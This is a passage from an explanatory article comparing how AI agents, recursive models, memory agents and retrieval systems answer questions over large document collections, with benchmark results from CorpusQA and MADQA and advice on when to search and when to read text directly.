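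The arrangement of the files also mattered. When the researchers put the whole collection into one big file, Codex's score fell from 89% to 83%. It searched more and read fewer selected passages, and it seemed unable to retrieve a document after finding it.

Memory helps with some of this. One task is to find a professional gamer from a chain of clues about a game, its developer and a founder's spouse. Codex's first command searched for "Riot Games" and "Brandon Beck", names that aren't among the clues, so it evidently had a good guess before it opened a file. An agent that searches for exact words depends heavily on knowing which words to try, but memory doesn't explain the 16-point lead, since GPT-5 had the same memory in both conditions.

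Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested recursive models on an easier version with 1,000 documents per question, always including those needed for the answer. The depth-1 model scored 91.3%, compared with 51.0% for an agent with BM25 and 70.5% for one that read everything in batches and summarized as it went. OpenCode, with the documents in files, scored 94.0%. So for finding a few facts in a large collection, a model's ability to run code over the text seems to matter much more than its ability to call itself.

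### Evidence in every document

Searching skips most of the text, so it is poorly suited to questions whose answers depend on all of it. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains questions of this kind about company reports, universities and real estate. A typical one asks for every company whose basic earnings per share are higher than its diluted earnings per share. Each document holds one row of the answer, so missing one can make the list wrong.

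Small error rates therefore add up. If a question covers 200 companies and a search has an independent 99% chance of finding the right figure for each one, it finds all 200 only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Some misses wouldn't change the answer, but a system that retrieves only a few dozen passages has almost no chance of answering correctly.

The researchers ran the questions at four sizes, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for every method. The memory agent reads the whole collection in chunks and carries forward notes of a fixed size.

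| Average size of the collection | Read directly | Memory agent | One-shot retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92,500 tokens | 80.2% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| 905,000 tokens | 50.7% | 45.0% | 17.4% |
| 3.7 million tokens | doesn't fit | 22.1% | 2.4% |
| 7.8 million tokens | doesn't fit | 11.1% | 1.2% |

Direct reading was the best method wherever the text fitted. At the larger sizes, one-shot retrieval sometimes returned fewer passages than there were documents, which made a correct answer impossible. The memory agent did much better, but it was still wrong about nine times in ten on the largest collections. A human expert answered 9 of 12 questions correctly at the smallest size, taking 18 minutes on average, and solved none at the two largest sizes within the 90-minute limit.

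Lu, Li and colleagues didn't test any agent that searches or writes code, so these scores don't show how well Codex or recursive models would do. There is reason to think such agents would do better. To make the answer key, the researchers had models extract the same fields from every document, then put the fields in a table and ran database queries on it. A recursive model could do the same, making one small call per document and comparing the results with a script. Its errors would then come mainly from the extraction, though with hundreds of documents even a few bad extractions could make an answer wrong.

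### One page among thousands

By contrast, about 83% of the questions in *MADQA*, the test introduced in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), need only one page. People wrote its 2,250 questions about 800 PDF files totaling 18,619 pages. Many pages are forms, tables or charts, so the text alone is often not enough.

The study's main agent searches with BM25 and then looks at images of the pages it finds. The study compares this agent with commercial one-shot retrieval services and with recursive models.

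| Model | One-shot retrieval | Search agent | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.6% | 82.2% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 80.6% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 67.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.8% | 58.5% | not tested |

Recursive models did worse than search agents in all three comparisons. The most extreme case was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which as a recursive model processed over 270 million tokens on the 500-question test set, cost $850 ($1.70 per question), and still scored 10 points below the search agent. Snowflake, the company behind the test, calls recursive models a cautionary tale in its summary, *Accuracy at What Cost?* That is fair for this task, where most of the collection is irrelevant and hundreds of sub-calls add little.

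Agents usually beat one-shot retrieval, but Gemini 3 Pro gained less than one might expect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13 points lower as an agent. On questions that combine several pages of one document, where an agent's ability to search again ought to help most, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher with one-shot retrieval (74.1%) than as an agent (66.8%). The two setups also used different search engines, Google's retrieval service and BM25, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an agent.

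People using the same BM25 tool also scored 82.2%, and 99.4% when they had the right pages. The study concludes that finding pages is the main bottleneck, which is probably right for people. For models, part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately filled a fifth of the test set with questions that no model had solved, so around 80% is close to the best score similar models could get.

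People also needed fewer searches, solving about half of the questions with their first query. Gemini 3 Pro solved about 12% with its first query and needed up to nine rounds to catch up. The final scores were the same, but on 107 questions only one side was right, people on 54 and Gemini on 53.

### When to search and when to read

Searching works so well inside a supplied text partly because the text is finite. If a command checks every line of the school's website for "reimbursement" and finds nothing, then the word isn't there, and the model can try another. When a web search finds nothing useful, the right page may just have ranked too low to be shown. But a finite text helps only if the agent's tools can search all of it. The agents in Liu and colleagues' study also searched a fixed collection that held every answer, and they often failed because they could get only five results at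 a time.

Exact matching also has limits. *MADQA* measured how well the words in its questions lead to the right pages. A single word from a question typically matched about 4,000 pages. A run of three words matched about one page, but this found only 51% of the evidence. An agent therefore does well if it can guess a phrase that the document uses, but badly if the question uses "fruit" and the document uses "watermelon". When the wording differs like this, it helps to read the text or have a second model read each piece.

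Reading a text directly is the safest choice when it fits in the window and the question concerns a few passages. Ordinary harnesses rarely improved accuracy much on such questions and sometimes lowered it. The exceptions are weak readers, which gain a lot from a harness, and people who ask many questions about the same text, who may save money by searching. Direct reading is clearly worse for bookkeeping, such as counting items or checking every claim against every other. A script does this better than a model's attention, and a recursive model is worth using when a program can't judge the individual items.

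If the text doesn't fit and the evidence is in a few places, an agent that can search repeatedly is the best choice, and it should have commands or scripts as well as a retriever. Its advantage probably comes from working in short steps. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* reports that agents' successful runs typically stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, even though the task involved whole software projects. (Longer runs failed more often, but agents also run longer on harder bugs.)

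The least settled case is a collection that is too large to fit in a model's context and has evidence in every document. A system has to process every document in full, since skipping any part can lose part of the answer, and on *CorpusQA* the method that did this still answered only 22% of questions correctly at 3.7 million tokens. Extracting the same kinds of facts from each document and computing the answer with code looks like the most promising approach, but it still needs to be tested at that size.
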